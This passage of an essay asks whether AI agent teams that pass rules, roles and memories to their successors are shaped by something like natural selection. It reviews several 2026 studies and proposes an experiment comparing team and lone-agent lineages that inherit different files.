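The results for teams are less consistent. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents while the tools available to them changed. Memory consistently improved the performance of single agents, but it gave teams no clear advantage in retaining what they could already do. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) describes a system that creates its own tools and specialist agents. Its score fell by 10.28 points when it could not create tools, but by only 1.72 when one general agent replaced the specialists. On those tasks, at least, creating specialist roles helped much less than creating tools.

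Nobody seems to have tested whether a team that had reorganised itself would do so in the same way again if its original roles were restored and its other files left alone. AGORA's check compares a team before and after a change, but only to decide which version to keep. Researchers moved Meta-Team teams to a different kind of task and found that the old rules did harm, but they moved the agents and the rules together.

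### Who does the selecting?

The argument for comparing AI agent teams to these other groups is that their members also inherit what earlier members built. A new agent may start with no memory of earlier work, yet read the rules, roles and warnings that its predecessors wrote. Like a termite mound, these files can long outlast all the agents that made them, and editing them changes what later agents do.

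Developers do the selecting among AI systems when they choose the benchmarks, set the budgets and decide which systems to keep. This doesn't defeat the parallel, because selection doesn't have to come from the organisms themselves. Predators do much of the selecting among termites, and a mound matters because it changes which termites survive. A team's rules could likewise change how well it does on a benchmark that somebody else chose.

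Buyers' preferences may still matter more than anything the agents build. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) gave new agents mutated copies of existing agents' prompts. When the market rewarded accuracy, the population became more accurate and used more text. When it rewarded low use of text, agents used less text and became less accurate, and a single founder's descendants made up 93% of the final population on average. A team may survive in such a market because its rules helped it, or because it already offered what buyers wanted.

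The lack of reproduction is a more serious problem. Most self-revising teams are a single line that changes over time, like the single mat of bacteria on a reed. A team can improve its rules by trial and error without competing with other teams, which may be very useful but is closer to learning than to natural selection. Hyperagents compete and produce copies, but they aren't teams.

Files are also easy to copy. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave the working memory of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, unchanged to other models. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, more than doubled its success rate. A team that writes a good file may therefore help its rivals as much as its successors. A developer can also easily delete the file, however useful it was.

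Copying weakens the claim less if adopting the file also means adopting the team's organisation. If a hundred other teams adopt a file that assigns one agent to write code and another to test it, the original team gains no advantage over them, but its way of working spreads. A file of general programming tips could spread just as widely without encouraging anyone to work in a team.

### An experiment that would decide it

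A decisive experiment would need many teams that compete and have successors. It could start with 20 lineages that all use the same model, ten as teams of four with a division of labour and ten as lone agents with the same tools and total budget as a team. In each generation, every lineage would work on new tasks, some of which resemble earlier ones. The lineages that solve the most tasks per dollar would produce more successors, and the worst would end. Any lineage could add or drop members.

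Separate populations would differ in what each successor receives:

- its own line's rules, roles and memories
- files of the same length from an unrelated line of the same kind
- irrelevant text of the same length
- nothing

Agents in all four conditions would put the same effort into writing. The irrelevant text would avoid the problem in TerraLingua, where making texts unreadable also gave the agents less to read.

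The main result would be the difference between the number of successors left by teams and by lone agents. Because the population stays at 20, the average line leaves one successor per generation. Suppose that when they inherit irrelevant text, teams leave 1.05 successors and lone agents 0.95, a gap of 0.1. If inheriting their own files changes this to 1.3 and 0.7, the gap grows to 0.6, and the files favour teamwork. If the gap stays at 0.1, the files don't favour teamwork, even if everybody solves more tasks. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) likewise argues that scores can rise, files can accumulate and behaviour can change without the system having formed a lasting ability.

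After several generations, the experimenters would swap files between teams that divide their work differently. In other teams, they would restore the original roles but leave the memories and rules unchanged. If the teams kept their old habits, those habits would more likely come from the model or the task than from the files.

Some populations should also start with a helpful outside structure, such as AGORA's competition, and lose it halfway through, to test whether the teams' own files could replace it. Running everything under two scoring rules, one for accuracy and one for low cost, would show how much the answer depends on what the experimenters reward.

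This experiment is feasible. AGORA's SkillOpt runs on web questions each took 4.5 to 16 hours for four rounds on two graphics chips. Five populations of 20 lines in each of the four basic conditions would make 400 lines. At that rate, running them all for four generations on eight chips would take 19 to 67 days. The swaps, the second scoring rule and a longer run would add time.

The claim would hold if inherited files gave teams a growing advantage over lone agents and the teams kept dividing up their work after the outside structure was gone. It would fail if the files helped lone agents just as much, or if successful teams kept shrinking to a single agent, as some of AGORA's did.
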